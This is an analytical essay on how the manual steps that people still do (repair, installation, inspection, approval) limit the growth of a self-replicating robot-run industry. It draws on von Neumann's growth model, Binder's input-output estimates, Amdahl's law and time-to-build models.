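# How far a few remaining manual steps limit the growth of robot-run industry

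## Robot-run production loops and the steps people still do

In robot-run industry, machines do nearly all the work, including making more machines. Robot arms already weld car bodies, driverless trucks haul ore at some mines, and a few plants run with nobody inside. But no chain of such plants can yet build a copy of itself from raw materials.

In a hypothetical factory that makes robots, robots do almost all the work. They unload the steel, machine the parts, assemble the arms and pack them. People only install new equipment, repair what breaks, inspect the finished robots and approve the start of each new line. Most of the robots go to build and run more factories of the same kind. How fast can this industry grow, and how much do the manual steps slow it down?

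How far the remaining manual steps limit growth depends on how they hold up production. A *manual step* is any step a person must still do, whether it is physical work such as a repair or a judgment such as an inspector's approval. There may be too few people for all the repairs, or machines may stand idle while they wait for an installer or an inspector. More machine work may be a poor substitute for the missing human work, or one careless step may ruin a product that took many steps done well to make. The effect of each problem is calculated differently, and a workload that looks trivial under one can be serious under another.

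### Growth with no manual steps

A robot factory can multiply only if the steel mills, chip plants, power stations and mines it depends on multiply too. A *production loop* is a set of machines, factories and suppliers whose output includes more of the same machines and factories. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double its capacity. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.693/g, so a loop growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years.

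The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, showed how to find the fastest growth that such a loop allows. In the model, each production process uses up fixed amounts of various goods and yields fixed amounts of others one period later. If process i uses a_ij of good j and yields b_ij, and runs at intensity x_i, then the economy can expand by a factor α each period only if, for every good j,

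α · Σ a_ij x_i ≤ Σ b_ij x_i (summing over the processes i).

Each period's output of a good must cover the next period's larger need for it. For any mix of processes, the good with the lowest ratio of output to use grows slowest and limits the growth of the whole economy. HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, a short textbook account, describes the solution as a search for the mix in which this slowest good grows as fast as possible. The result is the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

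Von Neumann's growth model rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that doubling all inputs doubles all outputs, that workers consume only necessities, which count as inputs, and that everything beyond those necessities goes back into production. It also assumes that the natural factors of production, "including labour, can be expanded in unlimited quantities". A manual step violates this last assumption because factories don't produce workers.

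Damon Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculated the von Neumann growth rate for American industry on the supposition that robots and computers had replaced every worker. A single-industry version shows how the calculation works. Let each dollar of yearly output use up *a* dollars of materials and energy, require a stock of *b* dollars of buildings and equipment, and wear out *d* dollars of that stock a year. What remains, 1 − a − d, can go into new capital, and every *b* dollars of new capital adds a dollar of yearly output. So

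g = (1 − a − d)/b.

With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.1 for *d* and 0.5 for *b*, growth is 0.8 a year. Binder's model has 398 sectors, taken from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In this model, *a*, *d* and *b* become the matrices A, D and B, and the growth rate g solves (I − A − D)v = gBv, where I is the identity matrix and v lists the relative sizes of the sectors in the fastest-growing economy.

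The growth rate depends on how many hours a week the machines run, since a plant that works more shifts gets more output from the same capital. Binder's central case assumes "emergency" utilization, in which plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, with realistic stops for maintenance. After paying for the robots and computers that replace the workers, the economy grows at 0.79 a year and doubles in 0.88 years. The table shows Binder's estimates, with each row adding a further cost to the row above.

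| Included in the model | Growth per year, current utilization | Growth per year, emergency utilization | Doubling time, emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers in place of workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice the capital in mining and fuel extraction | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
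| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The estimate for lags depends on the method. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets the lags industry by industry and gets 0.68 with robots and computers paid for.

The 0.79 figure depends on emergency figures that start from a survey. Roughly 7,500 establishments report their actual output and estimate what they could produce in a national emergency, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*. These estimates are the plants' own guesses about a situation that few of them have faced. The survey covers only manufacturing and publishing, so Binder takes the operating hours of mines, utilities and building firms from other statistics. That matters somewhat, because construction would be the largest sector of the fast-growing economy, at 19.5 percent of output compared with 4.7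 percent today.

The price of replacing workers matters more. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time workers. If robots cost ten times as much and the work needs ten times as much computing, growth at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to a year and a half. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, treats a tenfold cost increase as insignificant. The detailed tables don't really support that, though even the slower rate is far above any that a national economy has sustained.

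However, the calculation assumes that machines replace people but production otherwise stays as it was in 2017, in plants laid out for human workers, so better methods would raise the growth rate. Energy limits could lower it. Binder estimates that building up four times today's capital stock would use up most of the recoverable oil, and that an economy would grow at 0.45 a year if it ran entirely on solar power with batteries, or 0.50 if it ran entirely on nuclear power. A check against coarser tables for 18 industrial countries gave broadly similar results, so the figure does not seem specific to the United States.

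The rate also applies to an economy that has already shifted toward making machinery. Machinery would make up 17 percent of output, up from about 1 percent now, and consumer goods would nearly disappear. Binder expects that transition to take several years. He estimates that an economy that kept the new pattern but reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

So a doubling time of about a year is a reasonable baseline for a loop with full automation, fixed technology and complete reinvestment. It doesn't show how much the mechanic or the inspector would slow growth, because the model assumes machines already do their work.

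### Amdahl's law

The best-known arithmetic for a job that machines can speed up only in part comes from computing. Gene Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, was arguing against the idea that the future lay in computers with many processors working side by side. Some of the work in a program must happen in sequence, Amdahl pointed out, and extra processors do nothing for it. The paper contains no equations. Later writers turned the argument into what engineers call Amdahl's law:

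speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/p).

Here s is the fraction of the original running time that must stay sequential, and p is the number of processors that share the rest. As p grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

Amdahl's example was "housekeeping", or data management, which accounted for 40 percent of the instructions computers executed. That share had hardly changed in ten years, but Amdahl thought a specialized system might halve it. Halving it would make s 0.2, and twenty processors would then run the program 1/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2, times as fast as one. A million processors would run it just under 5 times as fast. Amdahl put the ceiling at five to seven times, allowing for a somewhat deeper cut in housekeeping.

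Amdahl's law does not establish that robot-run industry can grow by a factor of 1/s before it needs more workers, where s is the share of industrial work that people must still do. Binder comes close to proposing this limit in suggesting that if people must handle one task in 20 (s = 0.05), production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. The 1/s limit may well be right, but it does not follow from Amdahl's law because a growing industry differs from a computer program in ways that change the result.

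Amdahl's law predicts how much faster a job of fixed size will finish as processors are added. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) showed how much that prediction depends on the job's size staying fixed. John Gustafson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used a machine with 1,024 processors to run three physics programs in which 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula allows such programs a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported between 1,016 and 1,021. They had simulated more detail as they added processors, and had compared the running time with what a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. Loading the program took about as long for a large simulation as for a small one. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on a parallel machine with p processors, the speedup becomes s′ + (1 − s′)p, which rises without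 limit as processors are added.

Some manual steps in the robot factory take more work as output rises, while others are done only once. An engineer approves a robot's design once, whether the plant then builds a thousand robots or a million. Inspecting every finished robot takes more hours as output grows, and so does repair, since more machines mean more breakdowns. Installation work depends on how much capacity is added, which rises in step with output if the loop grows at a steady rate. Inspection, repair and installation therefore still put a ceiling on output, while one-off approvals mostly do not, although a loop that changes its designs often will need many of them.

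In the computer described by Amdahl's law, the other processors have nothing to do until the sequential part is finished. A factory can keep nine lines running while a mechanic works on the tenth, and a hundred mechanics can work on a hundred lines at once. Human work therefore limits industry mainly through the number of hours available, which grows if people move over from other jobs. It also causes delay, but only when something stands idle waiting for it.

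Finally, a speedup compares two levels of output. It does not measure how fast an industry moves from one to the other, so one loop could take four years to reach a ceiling that another reaches in forty. It also does not measure growth after the hours available for manual work run out.

### Which work the loop needs

Binder also broke down the labor that the fast-growing economy would need if people still did the work. This breakdown excludes most of the jobs discussed in debates about automation, because an economy that only builds more of itself has little use for waiters or lawyers. Construction trades, machinists, assemblers and other heavy-industry occupations make up most of the rest. Binder used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs, to divide these occupations into work activities, and weighted each activity by the number of people who perform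 it.

More than half of the work was either unnecessary in an automated plant or possible to do remotely. Much of it is paperwork, data collection and coordination. Another 6 percent is operating machines such as cranes and trucks, where the person supplies eyesight and control. About 8 percent is perception, such as reading an instrument, measuring a part or judging something by eye. The remaining 33 percent needs movement and dexterity. Half of this manual work takes place in factories and about a third outdoors, in places such as building sites. Maintenance and repair occupations, which also install much of the new equipment, account for 18 percent of the manual work, or about 6 percent of all the labor.

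These categories sort tasks by the equipment a machine would need, so they do not show which tasks people will have to keep. Of the jobs that bring people into the robot factory, installation and repair fall largely into that last 6 percent, but inspection belongs mostly under perception and approval under remote work, categories that Binder considers easier to automate. If inspectors and approvers stay, the reason is likely to be a law, an insurer or a wary customer, none of which the task list covers.

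Binder also relied on judgment to sort the activities, asking what it would take to automate each one, and describes the split between factory, outdoor and maintenance work as approximate. Factory workers spend some time fixing machines, and much maintenance is routine servicing.

Estimates of how much work people can do remotely are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* found that people could do 34 percent of tasks in the US economy remotely, based on the language model GPT-4o labeling every O*NET task as remote or not. The author checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. An earlier study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used survey questions, such as how often workers use email or go outdoors, and concluded that people could do 37 percent of jobs entirely from home. The two figures are close, but the first counts tasks and the second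 counts whole jobs. GPT-4o labeled all five of the most important tasks as remote in only 13 percent of occupations.

Binder's share for heavy industry is higher than Epoch AI's for the whole economy, although one would expect the opposite from comparing steelworkers with office staff. Part of the gap must come from the activities that Binder counts as unnecessary, and part from the weighting by number of workers. The rest probably reflects how each classifier treated borderline tasks. For example, a foreman's walk across the shop floor could count as coordination, which a camera and a phone could handle, or as physical presence. Enough decisions of that sort could move the totals by ten points or more. The 6 percent for installation, maintenance and repair may be less sensitive to them, since it depends more on how many people hold those jobs, but it is still an estimate of how workers spend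 their hours at present.

### Hours spent and hours required

The limit on a production loop is the time a manual step would take if everyone were trying to save human hours. Today's working hours don't measure this, because they reflect current wages, the layout of existing plants and habit. For example, an inspector may spend an hour on a machine, including fifty minutes walking over, taking measurements and filling in the report. If sensors take the measurements and software writes the report, the plant still needs an inspector, but only for ten minutes. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve each new production line doesn't determine how long the approval takes.

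Amdahl also distinguished the current share from the share that would remain after redesign. Housekeeping took 40 percent of the instructions, which alone would imply a ceiling of 2.5, but he reached a ceiling of five to seven by considering how far a designer could cut that share. In industry, the corresponding quantity is the *remaining manual share*, the human hours still needed per unit of output as a fraction of the hours needed before automation. Where the ceiling is the reciprocal of this share, small errors in the share change the ceiling greatly. A share of 6 percent gives a ceiling of about 17 times the original output, and 2 percent gives 50.

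The required hours can also exceed the recorded ones. Machine operators notice odd noises and slow leaks and clear jams as they work, and timesheets count those minutes as operating the machine. Without an operator, someone else has to do these tasks unless the machines can. The occupational data also come from plants with many human workers, so they contain few hours of robot repair, but an economy in which robots do the work would have many robots to repair. Plants that already run with skeleton crews would be a better place to measure the remaining manual share than industry in general.

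Even a careful measurement would hold only for the date it was made. Amdahl observed that it was always hard to see in advance how engineers would get past the obstacles in sequential computers ("If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks"), yet they had got past one after another.

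## Manual hours: how a fixed workforce limits output and then growth

### The labor ceiling

Suppose an economy spends L hours of work a year on producing Y₀ units of output, so that each unit takes L/Y₀ hours. Robots then take over everything except a remaining manual share s, and each unit takes only sL/Y₀ human hours. If everyone who used to work still works, and all of them do the remaining manual steps, output can rise to

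Y_max = L/(sL/Y₀) = Y₀/s.

This output is the *labor ceiling*. If 5 percent of the work remains manual, the ceiling is 20 times the original output, and if 1 percent remains, it is 100 times. The whole increase comes from moving the people who used to do the other 95 or 99 percent of the work to repair, installation, inspection and approval, with everyone working at the same pace and for the same hours as before.

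This derivation of the 1/s limit assumes that production needs machine work and manual work in fixed proportions, so extra robots cannot make up for a missing hour of repair. It also assumes that manual hours rise in proportion to output.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that human hours rise in step with output for knowledge work done with AI systems. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, a fixed fraction of which need a person's judgment. People also check the results and correct errors. A better AI system lowers the human effort per decision, but twice the work still takes twice the effort until the system needs no help at all. Liang's simulations match this almost exactly, but they add little support because the model assumes a fixed average effort per decision, and Liang concedes that the proportionality is an assumption. Human effort rises more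 slowly than output if one high-level instruction settles many smaller decisions, or if the system learns during the task and asks for help less often over time. Both could happen in a robot factory, since one approval can cover a whole design and robots that learn from each breakdown may need fewer repairs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a more general ceiling for AI research, where people and computers share a range of tasks and computers can do a fraction α of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. However much computing power they have, L researchers cannot raise research output above

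L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

As σ falls to 0 (fixed proportions), this becomes L/(1 − α). Since L is also what the researchers would produce without computers, the gain is again 1/s, with s = 1 − α. The ceiling is higher if tasks can partly substitute for one another. In Tadepalli's model, more efficient computers bring output closer to the ceiling, but only automating more tasks raises the ceiling. Similarly, adding robots to the factory raises output until the mechanics run out of hours. After that, output can grow only if the factory adds mechanics or reduces the work they have to do.

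A loop growing at a rate g reaches the ceiling after ln(1/s)/g years, where s is the remaining manual share. If the loop doubles every year, it can grow for 4.3 years with a manual share of 5 percent and for 6.6 years with 1 percent. Halving the share doubles the ceiling but delays reaching it by only one doubling time. Since s can be measured only roughly, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two seems quite possible, and it would change the date by a year.

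The date when workers run short depends more on how fast the loop grows. Annual doubling is close to Binder's result for full automation. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use cruder methods and also estimate about a year for the first doublings of self-replicating robots, though elsewhere in the note they give a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. At that pace, a loop with a 5 percent share would grow for 26 years before it ran short of workers.

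### Growth beyond the ceiling

Output can still grow after every available worker is busy, but robots no longer set the pace. Let N be the hours people can work, q the amount of manual work they get through per hour compared with today, and h the manual work that each unit of output needs, in hours at today's pace. Then Y = qN/h, and

growth of output = growth of N + growth of q + rate at which h shrinks.

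A mechanic who finishes the same repair sooner raises q. A robot that breaks down less often, or a machine that takes over part of the repair, lowers h. Each improvement belongs in only one of these terms.

Workforce growth adds very little to output. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment will rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5 percent, or about 0.34 percent a year. At that rate output would take two centuries to double. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past. High wages might well draw in retirees and immigrants, but children would still take just as long to reach working age. If people also became 2 percent more productive at manual steps each year (an assumed figure), output would double in about 30 years.

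To keep doubling every year, a loop must therefore get almost all its growth from reducing h, the manual hours per unit. With a fixed workforce working at a fixed pace, h has to halve every year. A repair that takes an hour when the loop reaches the ceiling can take no more than two minutes five years later, and about three and a half seconds after ten years.

Even a slower decline in manual hours per unit helps. If they halve every k years, the ceiling on output keeps rising, and a loop that doubles every year reaches it after log₂(1/s)/(1 − 1/k) years. Output then doubles every k years. The table gives the results for a loop that starts with a remaining manual share of 5 percent and never gains workers.

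| Manual hours per unit halve every | Years until the loop reaches the ceiling | Output at that point (start = 1) | Doubling time afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.3 | 20 | No growth |
| 10 years | 4.8 | 28 | 10 years |
| 5 years | 5.4 | 42 | 5 years |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 400 | 2 years |
| 1 year | Never | No limit | 1 year |

Halving the manual hours every five years postpones the ceiling by only 13 months. Its main effect is that output then keeps growing at about 14 percent a year instead of stopping. That would be extraordinarily fast for a national economy, but it is a fifth of the loop's earlier growth rate.

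Production experience would probably not reduce manual hours fast enough to sustain the earlier growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve, and they use three for the economy as a whole. Suppose manual hours per unit of output followed the same curve, falling by about a fifth with each doubling of everything produced so far. Once output growth slowed, experience would build up more slowly, and manual hours per unit would fall more slowly too. Growth would settle at one and a half times workforce growth, or about half a percent a year. It could continue at the old rate only if every doubling halved the manual hours per unit. Davidson and Hadshar cite an estimate that steep for the cost of robots, but it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data. All these figures describe costs or research spending,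 so they are only a rough guide to manual hours.

### Who would do the remaining work

Binder suggests that production could grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people. This assumes that people whose other work disappears take over the remaining tasks. Binder also expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, but the 20-fold figure doesn't depend on that.

This result depends on the remaining tasks taking 5 percent of the hours. If the one task in 20 still done by hand took a tenth of all working time, the ceiling would be 10. The result also depends on freed workers having the skills for the remaining work, living near it or moving, and wanting to do it.

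Workers would also have to switch jobs quickly. In a loop that doubles every year, the manual steps occupy 5 percent of the workforce at the start, 10 percent after one year, 20 percent after two and 80 percent after four. In the last year before the ceiling, half of all workers, or about 85 million people in the United States, would have to move into repair, installation and the other manual steps.

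Evidence on displaced workers gives some idea of how many find new work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who had held a job for at least three years and lost it between 2023 and 2025 because the plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had a job again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. The share with a new job fell sharply with age, from 72.9 percent among people aged 25 to 54 to 57.3 percent among those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent among those 65 and older.

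Former occupation made hardly any difference to whether people found work. About as many people from construction and maintenance jobs did (67.4 percent) as managers and professionals (65.3 percent). The survey counts any new job, including one just like the old one, so these figures don't show that managers can become mechanics. Many people seem to have taken a pay cut. Of those who went from one full-time job to another and reported their pay, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

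The share with a new job ranged from about 60 to about 73 percent across the country's regions. Those differences are modest, but they come from an economy in which most jobs are where people already live. A loop that builds its plants wherever land and electricity are cheap might be far from the office workers it has replaced.

Two-thirds is likely too low an estimate of the share of freed workers who would take some job in the loop during a boom. Some of the survey's respondents had lost their jobs only weeks earlier, and all of them were looking in an ordinary labor market. Mechanics' wages would be very high if the loop were short of them, and Binder thinks it plausible that more people would crowd into factories while the boom lasted. But far fewer than two-thirds might be able to learn to repair industrial robots within a year.

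If only a fraction f of the freed workers move into the manual steps, the ceiling falls from 1/s to

1 + f(1 − s)/s.

With s at 5 percent, this is 1 + 19f. If 66 percent of the freed workers move, the ceiling is 13.6 times the original output and the loop reaches it after 3.8 years instead of 4.3, so the loss is small. If a quarter move, the ceiling is 5.8 times. If only a tenth move, it is 2.9 times, and the loop runs short of workers after about 18 months. Binder's argument holds up well if much of the workforce can retrain, but rather badly if the remaining steps need rare skills.

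The 20-fold figure also assumes that all industries automate together, whereas a real loop would start as one part of the economy. If making the loop's output originally took a share w of all working hours, and the loop can eventually recruit a share p of the whole workforce, it can grow by a factor of p/(ws), where s is the remaining manual share. For example, a hypothetical loop that starts with a tenth of the workforce and has a remaining manual share of 5 percent can grow 20-fold with only its own former workers. If it can recruit half of the country's workers, it can grow 100-fold, which takes 6.6 years at annual doubling. Even then, its maximum output is only 10 times what the whole workforce could have produced by the old methods.

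The number of workers that robot-run industry can recruit depends on automation in the rest of the economy, since hospitals and schools will keep their staff unless machines replace them too. Binder points out that people may want to keep human babysitters and singers, and that this would not stop physical production from expanding. That is right if machines do all the physical work, but if the industry still needs mechanics, people who work as babysitters are unavailable to fill those jobs.

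### AI-directed human labor

AI systems could help people produce more in the available hours. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labor and expect it before robots are good enough to replace physical workers. People would wear sensors, such as a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI system would monitor their work and advise them as they did it. The system could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate many people on a complicated project. With this guidance, a former clerk might manage repairs that would otherwise require long training, which would ease the skills shortage.

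Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains, whose exact product is 12, and describe the whole note as rough. Not all of that gain would raise the labor ceiling.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar's estimate | Effect on the labor ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | Up to 2 times |
| Better-run organizations | About 3 times | Between 1.1 and 3 times |
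| More manual workers | About 2 times | None, if the ceiling already includes freed workers |

The figure for workers draws on studies of output within firms, mostly in manual jobs. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. A worker three standard deviations above, roughly the best in a thousand, would then produce 1.6 times the mean, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. Davidson and Hadshar round up to a doubling because AI guidance might let people outperform today's best workers. The average worker would therefore have to perform at least as well as the best in a thousand do now. Good instructions might provide some of that improvement, but they will not make anyone stronger or steady their hands.

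Their figure for organizations rests on firms two standard deviations above the mean, which are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a much lower estimate. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant, and only about a third of the spread comes from factors AI could plausibly fix, such as management practices and workers' education. Much of the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. On those figures, better management would add roughly 10 to 15 percent. Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmark, since two standard deviations above the mean is further out than the 90th percentile. Still, it seems right to exclude differences that no manager can remove, and a threefold gain looks hard to reach without them.

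The doubling from more manual workers comes from people who leave cognitive jobs for physical ones. The labor ceiling already assumes this move, so adding the doubling would count the same people twice.

That leaves an increase of about 2.2 to 6 times. With a remaining manual share of 5 percent, the ceiling would rise from 20 times the original output to between 44 and 120 times, and a loop doubling every year would reach it 1.1 to 2.6 years later. Even the full tenfold gain would delay this by only 3.3 years. The gain also happens only once, so after everyone works as well as AI guidance allows, growth beyond the ceiling is no faster than it would have been without the guidance.

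### Repair and installation

Because repair hours follow the number of machines and installation hours the number added, the two limit a growing loop in different ways. Let K be the number of robots, m the hours of repair that each needs per year, i the hours it takes to install one, and d the fraction that the loop scraps each year. A stock growing at a rate g needs gK new robots for growth and dK to replace the scrapped ones, so the hours needed are

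L = mK + i(g + d)K.

In an invented example, 10 million people each work 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 20 billion hours. Each robot takes 100 hours to install and needs 20 hours of repair a year, and a tenth of the robots are scrapped each year. If the number of robots doubles annually, a growth rate of 0.69, the workforce must supply 20 + 100 × (0.69 + 0.10) = 99 hours a year for every robot in service. The workforce runs out of hours at 202 million robots, when four-fifths of its hours go to installation.

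The loop does not stop growing at that point. It slows down, because repairs use up more of the time as the stock grows and leave less for installing new robots. Rearranging the equation gives

g = (L/K − m)/i − d.

The next doubling, to 404 million robots, takes 1.9 years instead of one and is the last. The loop reaches 600 million robots about six and a half years after the slowdown begins, then levels off near 667 million. At that level, each robot needs 30 hours of manual work a year, 20 for its own repairs and 10 for replacing the tenth of the stock that wears out annually, so maintaining the existing stock takes up all the working hours of the 10 million people.

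| Case | Growth first slows at | Growth stops near |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 202 million robots | 667 million robots |
| Half the installation hours | 336 million | 800 million |
| Half the repair hours | 225 million | 1,000 million |
| Scrapping rate doubled to 0.2 | 183 million | 500 million |

Installation hours mostly determine when a fast-growing loop slows down, so a robot that is easier to set up would keep annual doubling going for longer. The final size of the robot stock depends more on repair hours, and a more reliable robot would increase it more than easier setup would.

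The last row is relevant to the recommendation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The reasoning is that when an economy doubles every year, a durable machine is a negligible part of the total for most of its working life. This is good advice if robots install the replacements, but if people do, short-lived equipment uses up human labor, the scarcest input, and the loop may be better off with robots that cost more and last longer.

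Whether running the machines around the clock saves repair hours depends on what is being repaired. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* notes that buildings and pipelines decay mainly through weather and corrosion, regardless of use, while equipment with moving parts wears out roughly in proportion to its output. Longer operating hours therefore spread a building's upkeep over more output. For a robot arm, they mostly bring the next repair forward, so repair hours per unit of output stay about the same and m rises with the number of shifts.

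In the equation, the remaining manual share also rises with the growth rate. Binder assumes that one robot does the work of four full-time people, or about 8,000 hours a year. In the example, each robot needs 99 manual hours during rapid growth (1.2 percent of that total) and 30 once growth has stopped (0.4 percent). The manual share measured at a highly automated plant that has not expanded for years would therefore be too low for a loop that doubles every year, because the plant's records would cover many repairs but very little installation.

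## Manual delays: waiting for installation, inspection and approval

An approval may take an inspector only an hour of work but keep a finished factory closed for three months. During those months the factory makes nothing, and the machines it would have made cannot start making more machines. Only the hour of work counts toward the labor ceiling, so the approval has a negligible effect on that limit.

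### The critical path

A slow step delays a new factory's opening only if it is on the *critical path*, the chain of steps that must follow one another and takes the most time in total.

In a hypothetical project, a crew takes 20 weeks to put up a building and 6 weeks to install the machines. The owner then waits 3 weeks for an inspector, who needs a week for the tests, so the factory opens after 30 weeks. Meanwhile, a regulator spends 15 weeks approving the design of the robot that the factory will make. Halving the approval time would not open the factory sooner, because the building work takes longer. If the owner books the inspector to come three weeks earlier, as soon as the machines are installed, the factory opens after 27 weeks, although the inspector works as many hours as before.

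Tesla overlapped many steps when it built its Shanghai car factory in 2019. By early July it was already installing production equipment, although construction was not quite finished (Tang, 2019, *Tesla to Open Shanghai Gigafactory by Year End, City Official Says*). In late September the main building was basically complete, but the electrical substation still needed a few weeks (InsideEVs, 2019, *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Construction Progress September 20, 2019*). The substation began supplying power on October 17, the same day China's industry ministry published a list of newly approved manufacturers that included Tesla's Shanghai company. The ministry had carried out its review during construction, so a quicker review would probably have gained Tesla very little.

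Overlapping steps has limits. Nobody can pressure-test a boiler before a welder has finished it. Working ahead of an approval is also risky, since a builder who puts up walls before an inspector has passed the foundations may have to take them down again.

### Growth with a fixed delay

Suppose that K machines are at work and that, without any delay, the loop would grow at a rate b. The machines then turn out bK new machines a year. If each new machine must wait for a time τ before it can start, the machines that start today are those that the loop finished a time τ ago:

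dK/dt = b · K(t − τ).

On a steady growth path, K is proportional to exp(gt). Substituting this into the equation gives

g · exp(gτ) = b.

The loop grows by a factor of exp(gτ) while a machine waits. A loop that would double every 12 months without delays has b = 0.693. With a three-month delay, τ is 0.25, g falls to 0.597 and the doubling time rises to about 14 months. Output then takes 5 years instead of 4.3 to reach 20 times its original level, which is the labor ceiling when the remaining manual share is 5 percent.

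The same delay slows a loop much more when its machines are faster. If the machines worked ten times as fast, the loop would double every 37 days without the three-month delay and about every 80 days with it.

| Doubling time without delay | With a one-month delay | With a three-month delay | With a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.7 months | 13.9 months | 18.7 months |
| 37 days (machines 10 times as fast) | 54 days | 80 days | 167 days |
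| 3.7 days (machines 100 times as fast) | 15 days | 30 days | 81 days |

Faster machines help less and less because a larger share of them stands idle. The share of all machines built so far that are still waiting is 1 − exp(−gτ). With a three-month delay, that share is 14 percent in the first row of the table, 55 percent in the second and 88 percent in the third. In the second row, cutting the wait from three months to one would shorten the doubling time by almost a month.

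A fixed delay does not cap growth, though. A loop can double in less time than each machine waits, because many batches wait at once. To double every three months with a three-month delay, the loop needs machines that would double every six weeks without the delay. For very fast machines, g rises roughly with the logarithm of b. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about new technologies in general. If installation takes much longer than reinvestment, as it may for power plants, the pace at which builders complete installations limits growth.

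Economists call this kind of delay time-to-build. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, describes the simplest version, in which an investment becomes fully productive all at once after a fixed wait. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that such an economy has a single steady growth path but oscillates as it approaches that path. If the inspectors in a robot economy went on strike for a month, for example, no new lines would open that month. One waiting period later, fewer new lines than usual would be ready, because the lines that should have opened during the strike would have built nothing.

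Real waits also vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of three months, the loop with the tenfold faster machines doubles every 70 days rather than 80, because the lines that open early start multiplying sooner. Doubling takes longer if a factory needs ten separate approvals before it can open, because it must wait for the slowest one.

Waiting for a repair is different because it takes an existing machine out of use. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 1,000 hours of work, waits 48 hours for a mechanic and takes 2 hours to fix. It then works 95 percent of the time. A robot that works ten times as fast and wears out in proportion to its output breaks down after every 100 hours of work. With the same delay and repair time, it works only two-thirds of the time, so it produces 7 times as much as the slower robot instead of 10 times as much.

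### Construction lags

Binder's input-output model includes delays of this kind. For each good that goes into new capital, *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises the amount required to reflect the growth that the economy forgoes while the good waits to enter service. Faster growth makes waiting more costly, which slows growth, so Binder repeats the calculation until the two agree. Structures have one lag and equipment another. These are the growth rates per year at emergency utilization, after paying for robots and computers:

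| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Structures and equipment make up roughly equal parts of the capital in the fastest-growing economy, so a delay to either slows growth by a similar amount. With b at 0.79 and a half-year delay for everything, the single equation above gives 0.59, very close to the 0.58 from Binder's full model of 398 sectors.

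The lags in the table are shorter than construction times because builders commit materials gradually. In a six-month project, the first steel beam waits six months and the last fitting hardly at all, so Binder sets the effective lag at about half the construction time. That is reasonable for the building work, but a wait for final approval begins when all the capital is already in place, so the full wait is added to the lag for the equipment as well as the structure. A six-month build with no equipment lag gives growth of 0.73. A three-month wait for approval at the end adds a quarter of a year to both lags and reduces growth to 0.63, so the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 13. Doubling the construction time to a year would reduce growth less, to 0.68.

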